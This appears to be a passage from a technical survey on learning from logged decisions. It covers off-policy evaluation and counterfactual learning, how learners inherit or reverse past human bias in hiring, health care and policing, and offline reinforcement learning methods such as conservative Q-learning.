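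The scale of the loss also matters, which is unusual. In ordinary supervised learning, adding a constant to every loss makes no difference to which model is best. Here, suppose losses run from 0 for a perfect output to 1 for a terrible one. A policy that would never produce any of the recorded outputs has a weight of zero on every record. Its estimated loss is therefore zero, the best possible, with no variance to penalise. Swaminathan and Joachims avoid this by rescaling losses to run from −1 (best) to 0 (worst):

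δ′ = (δ − δ_max) / (δ_max − δ_min).

A policy that avoids the recorded outputs still scores zero, but zero is now the worst possible estimate. If λ is too large, the penalty can push the scores of all other policies above zero, so that avoiding the recorded outputs gives the best score again.

Their algorithm, POEM (short for Policy Optimizer for Exponential Models), applies this objective to policies that choose outputs at random according to a score. They tested it on four public datasets in which each item has several yes-or-no labels. To imitate a log, they trained a weak logging policy on 5 percent of the training data and had it guess the labels. The learner saw how many labels each guess got wrong, but not which ones. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per item on new data, over ten runs:

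| Dataset | Labels per item | Logging policy | Weighting without the penalty | POEM | Model trained on the correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 6 | 1.543 | 1.193 | 1.168 | 0.659 |
| Yeast | 14 | 5.547 | 4.635 | 4.480 | 2.822 |
| TMC | 22 | 3.445 | 2.808 | 2.197 | 1.189 |
| LYRL | 4 | 1.463 | 0.921 | 0.918 | 0.222 |

POEM clearly beat the logging policy on all four datasets. Most of the gain came from weighting alone, except on TMC, where the penalty contributed about half. The penalty's effect was statistically significant on every dataset, but tiny on LYRL. It made more difference on some datasets with a faster optimisation method, reducing the errors on Scene from 1.519 to 1.143. The last column shows how much information is missing when the training data contain only ratings of the logging policy's predictions.

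These tests were favourable in one respect, because the same guess about the same item always received the same loss. On a shopping site, by contrast, even a good recommendation usually gets no click. In *Joint Policy-Value Learning for Recommendation*, Jeunen, Rohde and colleagues (2020) used a simulated shop to study such rare and random rewards, and found that existing methods of this kind had difficulty learning from them. They also observed that variance penalties and self-normalisation both, in effect, keep the learned policy close to the logging policy. In *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, London and Sandler (2018) do this explicitly by penalising the distance between the two policies' parameters. In their experiments, this was competitive with the variance penalty and simpler to compute. All these methods may pass over a much better policy because it differs too much from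 the logging policy.

### Actions the log does not contain

None of these repairs helps with an action that the logging policy never took. Suppose the website has never shown option C. C might succeed with every visitor or with none, and the log would be the same either way. Any method that uses only the log must therefore give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. Swaminathan and Joachims note that if the logging policy never tries some outputs, one can construct cases in which the learner is sure to end up with an inferior policy, however much data it has.

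The usual measures of uncertainty don't reveal this problem. Plain weighting gives every record a weight of zero when evaluating "always C", so the estimated value and the estimated variance are both zero. A reward model will produce a more plausible number by treating C as similar to A or B. That number might well be right, but the log contains no data to test the assumed similarity.

Too little randomness causes a milder version of the same problem. In one experiment, Swaminathan and Joachims made their logging policy more and more deterministic, and POEM's advantage shrank until POEM did no better than always taking the logging policy's most likely choice. An operator that adds randomness can choose where to put it. *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026) works out which logging policy would allow the most precise comparison between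 two given policies.

### Logs without recorded propensities

Many logs contain no propensities, often because nobody chose at random. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) showed that one can sometimes still learn from them. If a company shows only advertisement A on Monday and only B on Tuesday, one can treat the two days together as a single policy that picks each half the time. This requires the two days' visitors to be alike and the company's choices not to depend on the data they generate. The comparison fails if, say, the company advertises umbrellas only when it rains.

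The method first estimates each propensity, π̂(a | x), from how often the action occurred in similar situations. It then divides each reward by the larger of this estimate and a minimum value τ. If the new policy takes only actions with a propensity of at least τ, the bias is at most the typical error in the estimated propensities divided by τ. With τ = 0.05, a typical error of 0.01 could bias an estimated success rate by up to 0.2.

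The minimum value also biases the estimate, but when the propensities are exact, the estimate is never too high on average. Strehl and colleagues consider this essential for a learner that searches freely among policies, since it won't favor a policy merely because the log contains little data about it. The same bias can make the learner miss an excellent policy whose actions were rare in the log.

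Strehl and colleagues tested the method on about a month of data from an online advertising company, covering about 880,000 advertisements, with 35 million records for training and 19 million for testing. With τ at 0.01, the estimated click rate of the learned policy was 0.0193, compared with 0.0154 for choosing at random among the advertisements that had already appeared on a page. Raising τ to 0.05 lowered the estimate for random choice to 0.0111, which gives an idea of how large the downward bias can be. A simpler approach, which predicted the click rate of every advertisement and picked the highest, had an estimated click rate of zero. They checked whether this approach had found good advertisements that the company had overlooked, but its choices were implausible.

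Estimated propensities can even be better than the true ones. In the example with 15 B records in 1,000, the observed frequency of B is 0.015. Using this instead of the true propensity of 0.01 lowers the estimate from 1.10 to 0.73, because it corrects for B having come up unusually often. *Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback* (2018) proposes using estimated propensities for a similar reason, and obtained less uncertain estimates when applied to advertisement design. With human decision-makers, unmeasured confounders make the estimates harder to trust.

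### Comparisons with live tests

Companies usually compare two systems with an A/B test, randomly assigning users to one or the other. *Unifying On- and Off-Policy Variance Reduction Methods* (2026) lists reasons not to test every idea this way. For example, engineers must first bring a prototype up to production standard, and companies can run only a limited number of tests. Off-policy evaluation is attractive if it can predict the results of these tests.

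Gilotte and colleagues checked its predictions against 39 A/B tests of Criteo's recommendation system, covering hundreds of billions of recommendations. They capped the weights at 100 throughout, because without a cap the estimates were too noisy to support any decision.

| Estimate | Correlation with the live result | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped | −0.15 | 64% |
| Clipped and self-normalised | 0.24 | 33% |
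| Self-normalised within groups of similar situations | 0.36 | 28% |
| Self-normalised separately for each situation | 0.49 | 16% |

The correlation for simple clipping was negative because clipping undervalued new systems, and most of the new systems in the sample were improvements. But the margin of error was ±0.35, so the true correlation could be zero or slightly positive. The best method was clearly useful, though its correlation of 0.49 leaves much of the variation unexplained.

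An invented example in the same paper shows why normalising over all customers together can fail. One customer in ten is registered and brings in 10 units on average, and the rest bring in 1, for an overall average of 1.9. A new system raises the average for registered customers to 12 and the true overall average to 2.1. If clipping removes 30 percent of the weight for registered customers and none for the others, the self-normalised estimate for the new system is 1.8, which is lower than the old average of 1.9.

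Other researchers could not check these results because the data were private. Saito and colleagues released a public dataset from ZOZOTOWN, Japan's largest online fashion shop, which had run two policies side by side for a week in November 2019. Across the whole range of items, the click rate was 0.35 percent for a policy that chose items at random and 0.50 percent for one that favoured items that had been getting clicks. Researchers can therefore estimate either policy's click rate from the other's log and compare the estimate with the actual rate.

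When Saito and colleagues estimated the random policy's click rate from 300,000 of the other policy's records, plain weighting had a typical error of 0.049 percentage points, about a seventh of the true rate. A reward model alone had an error of 0.103 points. The best method, a doubly robust estimate that shrinks large weights, had an error of 0.032 points. With only 10,000 records, the error of plain weighting rose to 0.19 points, more than the difference between the two policies. On the men's and women's ranges, the reward model alone was the most accurate method with the small sample but not with the large one. Choosing a method is therefore difficult in practice, because someone who has only a log can't tell which is closest to the truth. The dataset has just two policies, and the analysis assumes that clicks on one item don't depend on the items beside it.

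Results can be much closer when there are few actions and plenty of deliberate randomness. Gilotte, Aouali and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Contextual Bandit with Counterfactual Sample Identification*, studied a Criteo system that selects the layout of banner advertisements. It made 5 percent of its choices uniformly at random and received several million clicks a day. The table shows clicks as a percentage of those for the existing model:

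| New model | Offline estimate | Range from the live test |
|---|---|---|
| Existing method, fewer inputs | 94 | 92–95 |
| New method, fewer inputs | 99 | 98–99 |
| New method, all inputs | 101.5 | 100.4–100.5 |
| Existing method, a quarter of the users' data | 99.5 | 99.5–99.7 |
| New method, a quarter of the users' data | 100.4 | 100.0–100.2 |

The offline estimates separated the better models from the worse ones but overstated both gains. The team also trained a policy directly to maximise its weighted estimate. On held-out data, the estimate showed an improvement with high confidence, but the live results didn't match it. The team suspects that showing one banner slightly changes how a user responds to later ones, which the method assumes doesn't happen. They couldn't explain why this would hurt the directly trained policy more than the others.

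Offline estimates can identify the better of two algorithms more reliably than a live test. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) reports 10,000 simulated trials with two fairly similar algorithms. Comparing average results in an A/B test picked the worse algorithm 27.49 percent of the time, while weighted estimates from a log of just one of the algorithms did so 9.05 percent of the time. Each offline estimate was less accurate on its own, but both came from the same data. If the log happened to include unusually keen users, both estimates rose together and the difference between them was largely unaffected. In an A/B test, each algorithm serves a different group of users, so chance differences between the groups can distort the comparison.

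Recent work uses this finding to improve live tests. Konishi and colleagues designed a way of analysing A/B tests that, in experiments based on a video site's logs, needed half as much data as existing methods to make as few wrong choices. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, notes that new systems often make the same choice as the old one, and that the user's reaction then adds noise without showing which system is better. His method treats the test as a log and weights each record by the difference between the two policies' probabilities, divided by the overall probability of the action, so records on which the policies fully agree get zero weight. He proved that, with the best baseline, the result is never more variable than the standard comparison. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) takes a similar approach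 and still calls A/B testing the gold standard. Konishi and colleagues likewise say that offline evaluation usually serves as a preliminary screen, with a live test for the final decision.

### The reward in the log

A large enough log will give a good estimate of a new policy's average recorded reward if it covers the relevant actions, the propensities are right and earlier choices don't affect later ones. That reward can be anything somebody chose to record, and in Jeunen and Gupta's definition it may combine several signals, even conflicting ones. At Criteo and ZOZOTOWN the reward was clicks, so even a perfect estimate would have predicted only how often people clicked.

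## When a learner inherits the bias of past decision-makers

"Bias in, bias out" is a common summary of what happens when a program learns from prejudiced decisions. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) concludes that an AI system will reproduce the bias in its training data, whether the data record discriminatory decisions, as at St George's medical school, or come from a biased sample.

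Behaviour cloning inherits the bias of past decision-makers because it aims to reproduce their decisions. But many learners instead predict outcomes, such as whether the people a firm hired did well. Past prejudice then affects the log mainly by determining whose outcomes it contains. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) showed that a learner trained on such a log can become more favourable to a group as past decision-makers become more prejudiced against it, which they call bias reversal.

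### One log, three predictions

Suppose a firm receives 100 applications from each of two groups, and all 200 applicants have identical records. Half of each group are strong applicants, with an 80 percent chance of succeeding in the job, and half are weak, with a 40 percent chance. Interviewers can tell the strong applicants from the weak ones, but they don't record the difference. They hire anyone from the favoured group with at least a 30 percent chance of success but require at least 50 percent from the disfavoured group. The firm therefore hires all 100 favoured applicants, of whom 60 succeed, and the 50 strong disfavoured applicants, of whom 40 succeed.

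An engineer could use this log to train a learner in three ways:

| What the learner predicts | Favoured group | Disfavoured group |
|---|---|---|
| Success, using only the people the firm hired | 60% | 80% |
| Whether the firm hired the applicant | 100% | 50% |
| Success, counting everyone the firm didn't hire as a failure | 60% | 40% |

If the firm had hired everyone, 60 percent of each group would have succeeded, so an accurate learner would rate the groups equally. A learner trained on the outcomes of people the firm hired overrates the disfavoured group, because the log has outcomes only for that group's strong members. A learner trained on the hiring decisions reproduces the interviewers' prejudice. A learner that counts the unhired as failures also underrates the disfavoured group, because 20 of the 50 people the firm turned away would have succeeded.

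Rambachan and Roth prove that prejudice pushes the three predictions in these directions under fairly general conditions. In the hiring version of their model, the decision-maker hires an applicant when

E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c + τR.

Here Y is one if the applicant would succeed and zero otherwise, X is what the log records, and U is what the interviewer noticed but the log omits. R is one for the disfavoured group and zero for everyone else. The ordinary bar is c (0.3 in the example), and τ is the amount that prejudice adds to it (0.2 in the example).

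Their reversal theorem shows that when the learner uses only the people the firm hired, the predicted success of disfavoured applicants can rise but never fall as τ increases. The prediction equals the average success of everyone with that record, plus the average advantage that hired people have because of what the interviewer noticed. Increasing τ raises the hiring bar and removes the least promising hires, so the average advantage of the rest goes up. In the example, the average success is 60 percent and the advantage is 20 points.

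The inheritance theorems cover the other two rows of the table. If S is 1 for a person the firm hired and 0 otherwise, the learner predicts either S or Y × S. A higher bar for disfavoured applicants means that fewer of them have S = 1, so both predictions for them can only fall. The prejudice affects the label itself here, whereas in the reversal theorem it affects only who is in the sample.

"Reversal" means that prejudice raises the learner's prediction for the disfavoured group, though the prediction may remain lower than the favoured group's. Suppose the disfavoured group's strong members had a 55 percent chance of success and its weak ones 30 percent. An unprejudiced firm would hire them all, and the learner would predict 42.5 percent. The prejudiced firm would hire only the strong ones, and the learner would predict 55 percent, still below the favoured group's 60.

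The same logic applies to police searches, although there prejudice adds labels instead of removing them, because it leads to more searches. Officers who search Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion find contraband in a smaller share of those searches, so a learner trained on the results predicts a lower risk for Black pedestrians. Rambachan and Roth also note that affirmative action could have the opposite effect, because a learner trained on the results of people admitted under a lower bar would become less favourable to their group.

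They tested these predictions on data from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, which recorded over 4 million stops and 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They treated the officer's stated reason for a stop as the information missing from the log. To create logs with different amounts of prejudice, they deleted searches of people whose predicted risk fell below a chosen bar, and set that bar lower for Black pedestrians. As the Black share of searches rose from 80 to 95 percent, a learner trained on search results placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half. Learners trained on the search decision, or on a label that treated unsearched people as carrying nothing, placed more of them there. The effect can therefore appear in realistic data with an ordinary statistical model. But the added prejudice was artificial and took exactly the form assumed in the theory, so the exercise doesn't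 show how the officers' real prejudices would affect a learner.

### What the reversal depends on

Bias reversal requires decision-makers to use relevant information that the log omits. If the interviewers couldn't tell strong applicants from weak ones and hired half of the disfavoured group at random, 60 percent of those hires would succeed, the same as in the favoured group. A learner trained on outcomes would neither inherit the prejudice nor reverse it. The result would be similar if interviewers relied on impressions unrelated to success. This may be common, since the extra information New York's bail judges had seems mostly to have misled them.

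The prejudice must also be what economists call taste-based discrimination, in which the decision-maker acts as if hiring from the group carried an extra cost but still ranks its members correctly. Underrating everyone in the group by the same amount has the same effect. Random errors about individuals don't overturn the result, under a technical condition on how the errors are distributed. But a stereotype that changes the ranking within the group can overturn it. If interviewers hired only the weak members of the disfavoured group, perhaps because they seemed more deferential, the success rate among people hired would be 40 percent for that group and 60 percent for the other, and the learner would disfavour the group.

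Rambachan and Roth also assume that the log measures outcomes without bias. If managers recorded half of the disfavoured group's successes as failures, its hires' 80 percent success rate would appear in the log as 40 percent, which would more than cancel the reversal.

Leaving group membership out of the data also changes the result. In the example, a learner that couldn't distinguish the groups would have data on 100 successes among 150 hires, so it would predict 67 percent for everyone. If other details such as names reveal the group, the reversal remains. These proxies would then help the disfavoured group, although people usually worry that they let a learner discriminate. When the record reveals the group only partly, the effect can go in either direction.

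Even when reversal helps a disfavoured group, the prediction is wrong, and the error can be expensive. In *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, Jin (2022) compared a firm's profits when it screens disadvantaged applicants with a reversing learner and when it uses a learner that copies past decisions. Jin found that the reversing learner earns more up to a certain level of past prejudice, above which the copying learner earns more.

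Extreme cases help explain this. If past decision-makers hired nearly everyone, the hired people's outcomes are close to representative of the group, while a learner that copies the decisions will hire nearly everyone, qualified or not. If they hired only a few outstanding people, a learner trained on those people's outcomes will greatly overrate everyone else, while one that copies the decisions will hire almost nobody, which at least avoids losses. But the comparison concerns profit, not fairness, and includes only these two simple learners.

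A more sophisticated learner would still not know how the rejected applicants would have done. In the example, given only the log, all, some or none of the 50 rejected applicants might have succeeded, so the disfavoured group's true success rate could be anywhere from 40 to 90 percent. Counting the unhired as failures assumes the lowest possible rate.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this problem for comparisons between algorithms and human decision-makers. When the humans had information that the log doesn't include, the data may give only a range for how well an algorithm would do. To get a single answer, the paper assumes that selected and unselected people with the same record would have done equally well on average, and that everyone had some chance of being selected. In the example, the first assumption is false because the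 firm turned away only weak applicants.

### Biased outcomes in health care

A biased outcome measure can do harm even when the log has an outcome for everyone. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial program that American health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply programs of this kind to roughly 200 million people a year. The program in the study predicts a patient's medical costs for the next year from insurance claims, and doesn't use race. At the hospital studied, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically, and doctors considered those between the 55th and 97th.

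The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The program forecast costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. Counts of illnesses depend partly on who sees a doctor and gets a diagnosis, but laboratory measures of diabetes, anaemia and kidney function also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

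Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. Because of this gap, even an accurate forecast of costs would underestimate Black patients' needs, and more cost data would not help. To estimate the effect, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those qualifying automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

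They also trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome that each one predicted. The table describes the 3 percent of patients that each model scored highest:

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
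| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three outcomes are reasonable measures of who needs help, and the models differ much less in accuracy than in whom they select. Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group.

Doctors corrected little of the bias, although they could consider information the algorithm lacked. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who entered the care programme. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 percent.

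The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with costs cut this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758, without any change to the training method.

A hospital can often find a better measure of health in its records, but an employer or university may have only past evaluations. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) propose changing the inputs instead. They represent each candidate by explicit criteria relevant to the decision, which makes it harder for the learner to pick up irrelevant cues that past evaluators favoured. Models trained this way had smaller disparities between groups and selected better candidates by the measures available. But the learner still learns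 how much each criterion matters from the past evaluations, so it could undervalue a criterion if past evaluators did.

Language models that screen résumés learn from human writing in general, so their biases are less closely tied to any one employer's. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen of them on paired résumés with Black- and White-sounding names, using 24,024 paired postings for each model. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, called back applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often, similar to the pattern in experiments with human employers. Later models favored applicants with Black-sounding names. This may reflect later training against discrimination, though an audit of a model's choices can't establish the cause. This shift is not evidence for Rambachan and Roth's bias reversal, which concerns models trained on the outcomes of selected people.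 The audit suggests that a bias in the source material need not survive later training, and that removing it doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

### Hiring with and without exploration

Li and colleagues used their hiring data to test how a learner's design affects the quality and diversity of the people it selects. They trained two learners on applications from 2016 and 2017. The learners then chose among 39,947 applicants from January 2018 to April 2019. Each selected as many people as the recruiters had.

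The supervised learner ranked applicants by their predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring learner ranked them by

predicted chance of hire + 1.96 × B,

where B is larger for applicants whose records are unusual compared with the training data. This score is an upper confidence bound, an optimistic estimate of the applicant's chances and so the opposite of pessimism. Optimism makes sense here because an interview with an unusual applicant also provides information that can improve later choices.

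| Who or what selects interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised learner | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring learner | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

About 13 percent of applicants were Black or Hispanic. Compared with the recruiters' choices, the supervised learner more than halved these applicants' share of interviews, while the exploring learner more than doubled it. Both learners did much better than the recruiters by the firm's own standard. The recruiters could therefore have chosen interviewees who were both more diverse and more likely to be hired.

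The supervised learner's result doesn't necessarily contradict bias reversal, even though Li and colleagues trained it only on the outcomes of people the firm had interviewed. An important condition for reversal was probably missing, because these recruiters knew little that the log omitted. The outcome was also a hiring decision by managers, who may have been prejudiced themselves.

The hiring rates for the two learners are estimates, which Li and colleagues checked in three ways.

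The researchers first looked at applicants the firm had interviewed, since they knew those outcomes. They had each learner pick the better half of this group and compared its picks with those of a model of the recruiters' choices. The firm had hired 16.7 percent of the people that only the supervised learner picked, compared with 7.5 percent of those that only the recruiter model picked. For the exploring learner, the figures were 16.6 and 6.3 percent. This comparison doesn't require guessing missing outcomes, but it covers only the people the firm interviewed.

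The estimates of 32 and 27 percent came from inverse propensity weighting, which was used to cover the whole applicant pool. Every applicant the learners chose had an estimated interview probability above zero, so the log met the coverage condition. The remaining risk was that recruiters had used relevant information missing from the data.

Applicants were randomly assigned to recruiters, which made it possible to test whether recruiters were good at using hidden information. If they were, applicants who passed a strict recruiter should have been hired more often than those who passed a lenient one. They weren't, and if anything, those who passed a lenient recruiter were hired slightly more often.

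Li and colleagues also looked at people who got an interview only because they happened to have a lenient recruiter. The firm hired 8.5 percent of those with high scores from the supervised learner and 5.6 percent of those with low scores. For the exploring learner, the figures were 8.5 and 6.3 percent. Both differences are in the expected direction but small compared with their statistical uncertainty. These marginal cases are therefore only weak evidence that the learners choose better people, though the comparison of strict and lenient recruiters is still useful evidence against hidden selection.

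Removing race, ethnicity and sex from the exploring learner's data lowered the Black and Hispanic share from 24 to 14 percent, which was still above the recruiters' share. The hiring rate fell slightly. The Asian share rose from 43 to 63 percent. Asian applicants were common in this pool, so including race had made them look less unusual. Without it, their less common education or work experience counted for more.

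Requiring the supervised learner to match the racial makeup of the applicant pool lowered its estimated hiring rate to about 10 percent. But Li and colleagues applied this quota to every batch of 100 applicants, so the learner usually had to choose one Black or Hispanic applicant from each batch, whether the batch contained several good ones or none. A quota applied over a longer period might have done better.

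### When choices become the next log

Once a firm starts using a learner, the learner's choices determine whose outcomes enter the next log. Retraining on that log therefore tends to correct errors in a group's favour but preserve errors against it. In the worked example, a firm that relied on the reversing learner would hire the whole disfavoured group and find that 60 percent of them succeed, not the predicted 80, so retraining would correct the prediction. But if a learner underrates a group so badly that the firm hires none of its members, the firm gets no new outcomes that could correct the error.

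In a simulation, Li and colleagues altered the 2018 data so that Black applicants became steadily better, until the firm would have hired every Black applicant it interviewed. The exploring learner soon selected more Black applicants and detected the improvement. The supervised learner took much longer to detect it because it rarely selected any.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) formalizes the loop and also covers cases where deploying a model changes the population, for instance because applicants adapt to it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a related loop in which decisions affect who remains in the candidate pool. One of two groups may eventually disappear from the pool, and then even a learner that explores would have nobody from that group to choose.

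In predictive policing, software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the matching area and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of that colour. Each crime found in an area therefore makes future visits there more likely, which leads to more crimes being found there.

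If the two areas have the same crime rate, the police never learn this. Each area's long-run share of patrols is random, and its distribution depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely.

Unequal rates produce a more extreme result. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to area A and 11 percent of visits to area B. If area A currently gets a share x of the patrols, its expected share of newly found crimes is

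0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x)).

This is less than x unless one area already gets all the patrols. If patrols start evenly split, A accounts for 47.6 percent of new crimes, so its share of patrols tends to fall, which lowers its share of the next crimes. Ensign and colleagues proved that B eventually gets all the patrols. They consider an allocation good if patrols are in proportion to crime, which would give A 47.6 percent of them.

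Crime reports from residents reduce the problem, because they enter the log regardless of where officers patrol, but they don't remove it. Suppose area B has twice as much crime as area A, and the police give reported and discovered crimes equal weight. Area A should get a third of the patrols, but the model's formula gives it 27 percent.

The loop exists because the urn counts the crimes found in an area without adjusting for how often the police looked there. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding records of discovered crimes in proportion to how often police visit the area. If the officer goes to A 90 percent of the time, the police drop 90 percent of the crimes discovered there and 10 percent of those discovered in B. This has the same effect on average as inverse propensity weighting, and in the model it leads to the right allocation. Crimes that residents report don't need this correction.

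They tested the idea with data from Oakland, California. The police had recorded 609 drug incidents in the busiest area and 7 in an area chosen at random, although estimates based on public health data put daily drug use at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents respectively. Without the correction, the urn model eventually assigned every patrol to the busiest area, which should have received 61 percent of them. With the correction, that area's share moved towards 61 percent. They also simulated PredPol, a commercial policing program. Its uncorrected allocations varied widely between runs, while the corrected ones fluctuated around the right share.

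All of this assumes that officers find crime, and residents report it, in proportion to how much occurs. If officers overlook drug use in one area and record it in another, the outcome measure is biased, and weighting by visits will not correct that bias. The model also uses only crime counts, so it can't show how strong the loop would be in a department that used other information.

When people follow a biased model's recommendations, their logged decisions can also reflect its bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with help from simulated AI systems that favoured certain races. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the recommendations up to 90 percent of the time. An employer that later trained a model on such decisions, believing they were independent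 human judgements, would be training it partly on the earlier system's biased recommendations.

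## Learning sequences of decisions without new trials

The methods for logged bandit feedback assume that one choice has no effect on later situations. This is a poor assumption in intensive care, because the fluid a patient gets in the first hour changes the condition the doctor has to treat in the second. Offline reinforcement learning drops this assumption, and each step in its log records a situation s (usually called a state), an action a, a reward r and the next state s′.

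### The long-run value of an action

An action that earns nothing immediately can still be worth taking because of where it leads. The long-run value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses the best actions from then on. These values satisfy

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. A learner that knew every value would only have to pick the action with the highest one.

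Q-learning, the classic method, starts from arbitrary guesses and corrects them using one recorded step at a time:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

The step size α controls how far each record moves the estimate. Suppose the current estimate is 40, the recorded action earned no reward, and the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 60. With γ = 1 and α = 0.1, the new estimate is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 42. Repeating these updates over the whole log passes information about a late reward back to the decisions that led to it.

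Q-learning can use logged data because its update works the same way whoever chose the recorded action. But the update takes the maximum value over all available actions, including those that nobody took. In large problems, a neural network estimates these values, and it outputs a number for any action.

### How unrecorded actions inflate the estimates

Suppose a hospital scores each patient's recovery from 0 to 100. Doctors gave 2,500 patients the standard treatment, and these patients scored 60 on average. They started another 1,000 similar patients on a new drug and chose a dose an hour later:

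| Dose | Records | Average recorded score | Network's estimate | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Medium | 100 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| High | 0 | none | 90 | 20 |

The score rose by 20 points from the low dose to the medium dose, so the network predicts another 20-point rise from medium to high. In fact, the high dose is toxic. Q-learning takes the maximum of 50, 70 and 90, so it values starting the drug at 90 and chooses it over the standard treatment. Patients treated under this policy get the high dose and score 20. The error has spread to the first decision, even though the log had plenty of records for both options there. More records from the same doctors won't correct the estimate of 90 unless someone tries the high dose.

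Taking a maximum creates this problem even when the network's errors are balanced. If ten unrecorded actions are all worth 50, and each estimate is equally likely to be 20 points too high or too low, the highest estimate will be 70 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. These overestimates also accumulate over long sequences. With γ = 0.99, an extra 5 points at every step adds up to 495.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) demonstrated the problem with a simulated one-legged robot. One program learned to hop by trial and error, while a second used the same algorithm and trained on the same records but chose none of the actions. The second did much worse in every trial. The failure persisted even with a log of a million steps and a lot of added randomness. When the records came from an expert, the learner soon switched to actions the expert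 would not have taken, because it had wrongly given them high values.

### Keeping the learner within the evidence

One remedy is to keep the learner close to the logging policy. Fujimoto and colleagues trained a network to propose actions like those in the log, allowed small adjustments to them, and had the learner choose the proposal with the highest value. In the hospital example, the proposals would be the low and medium doses, so the highest value would be 70. Fujimoto and colleagues also proved that, in a finite environment without randomness, a learner restricted in this way does at least as well as the logging policy from any state in the log.

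*A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does something simpler. For actions that are numbers, such as doses, it trains the policy to maximise

λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

where a is the recorded action and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is behaviour cloning. This one addition to an ordinary online algorithm was enough to match the best offline methods of the time. Its drawback is that it pulls the learner towards what was common in the log, so in the example it would count against the medium dose, which only one doctor in ten chose. Offline preference training for language models restrains the learner in a similar way.

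Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, lower the estimates instead of restricting the policy. Their learner minimises

c (E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_D[Q(s, a)]) + ½ E[(Q(s, a) − target)²].

The squared term fits the values to the recorded results in the usual way. The remaining terms form a penalty, and c sets its strength. In the penalty, μ concentrates on the actions the learner currently rates highly, and D is the mix of actions in the log. Training therefore lowers the values of the highly rated actions and raises those of the logged actions. The log has no results for the high dose to counteract the penalty, so the estimated value of that dose falls until the learner no longer rates it highest.

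The method also changes the estimates for recorded actions. Suppose the learner now favours the medium dose, which makes up a tenth of the log. With c = 1, its estimate falls from 70 to 61, while the estimate for the low dose rises from 50 to 51. The low dose is slightly overrated, but the estimate for the policy the learner would follow is too low, as Kumar, Zhou and colleagues prove it will be if c is large enough. The penalty also halves the medium dose's advantage over the low dose, so a larger c could make the learner pass over the medium dose.

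Implicit Q-learning, which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) introduced, never asks for the value of an unrecorded action. It estimates the value V(s) of a state from the recorded actions only, by minimising

|τ − 1(u < 0)| u², with u = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here 1(u < 0) is one when u is negative and zero otherwise. At τ = 0.5, errors in both directions count equally and V is the average over the log. A higher τ gives more weight to actions that are better than V, which moves V towards the best recorded action. In the example, V at the dosing decision is 52 when τ is 0.5, 54 when τ is 0.7 and 68 when τ is 0.99. Of these settings, only τ = 0.99 makes starting the drug look better than the standard treatment, which has a value of 60.

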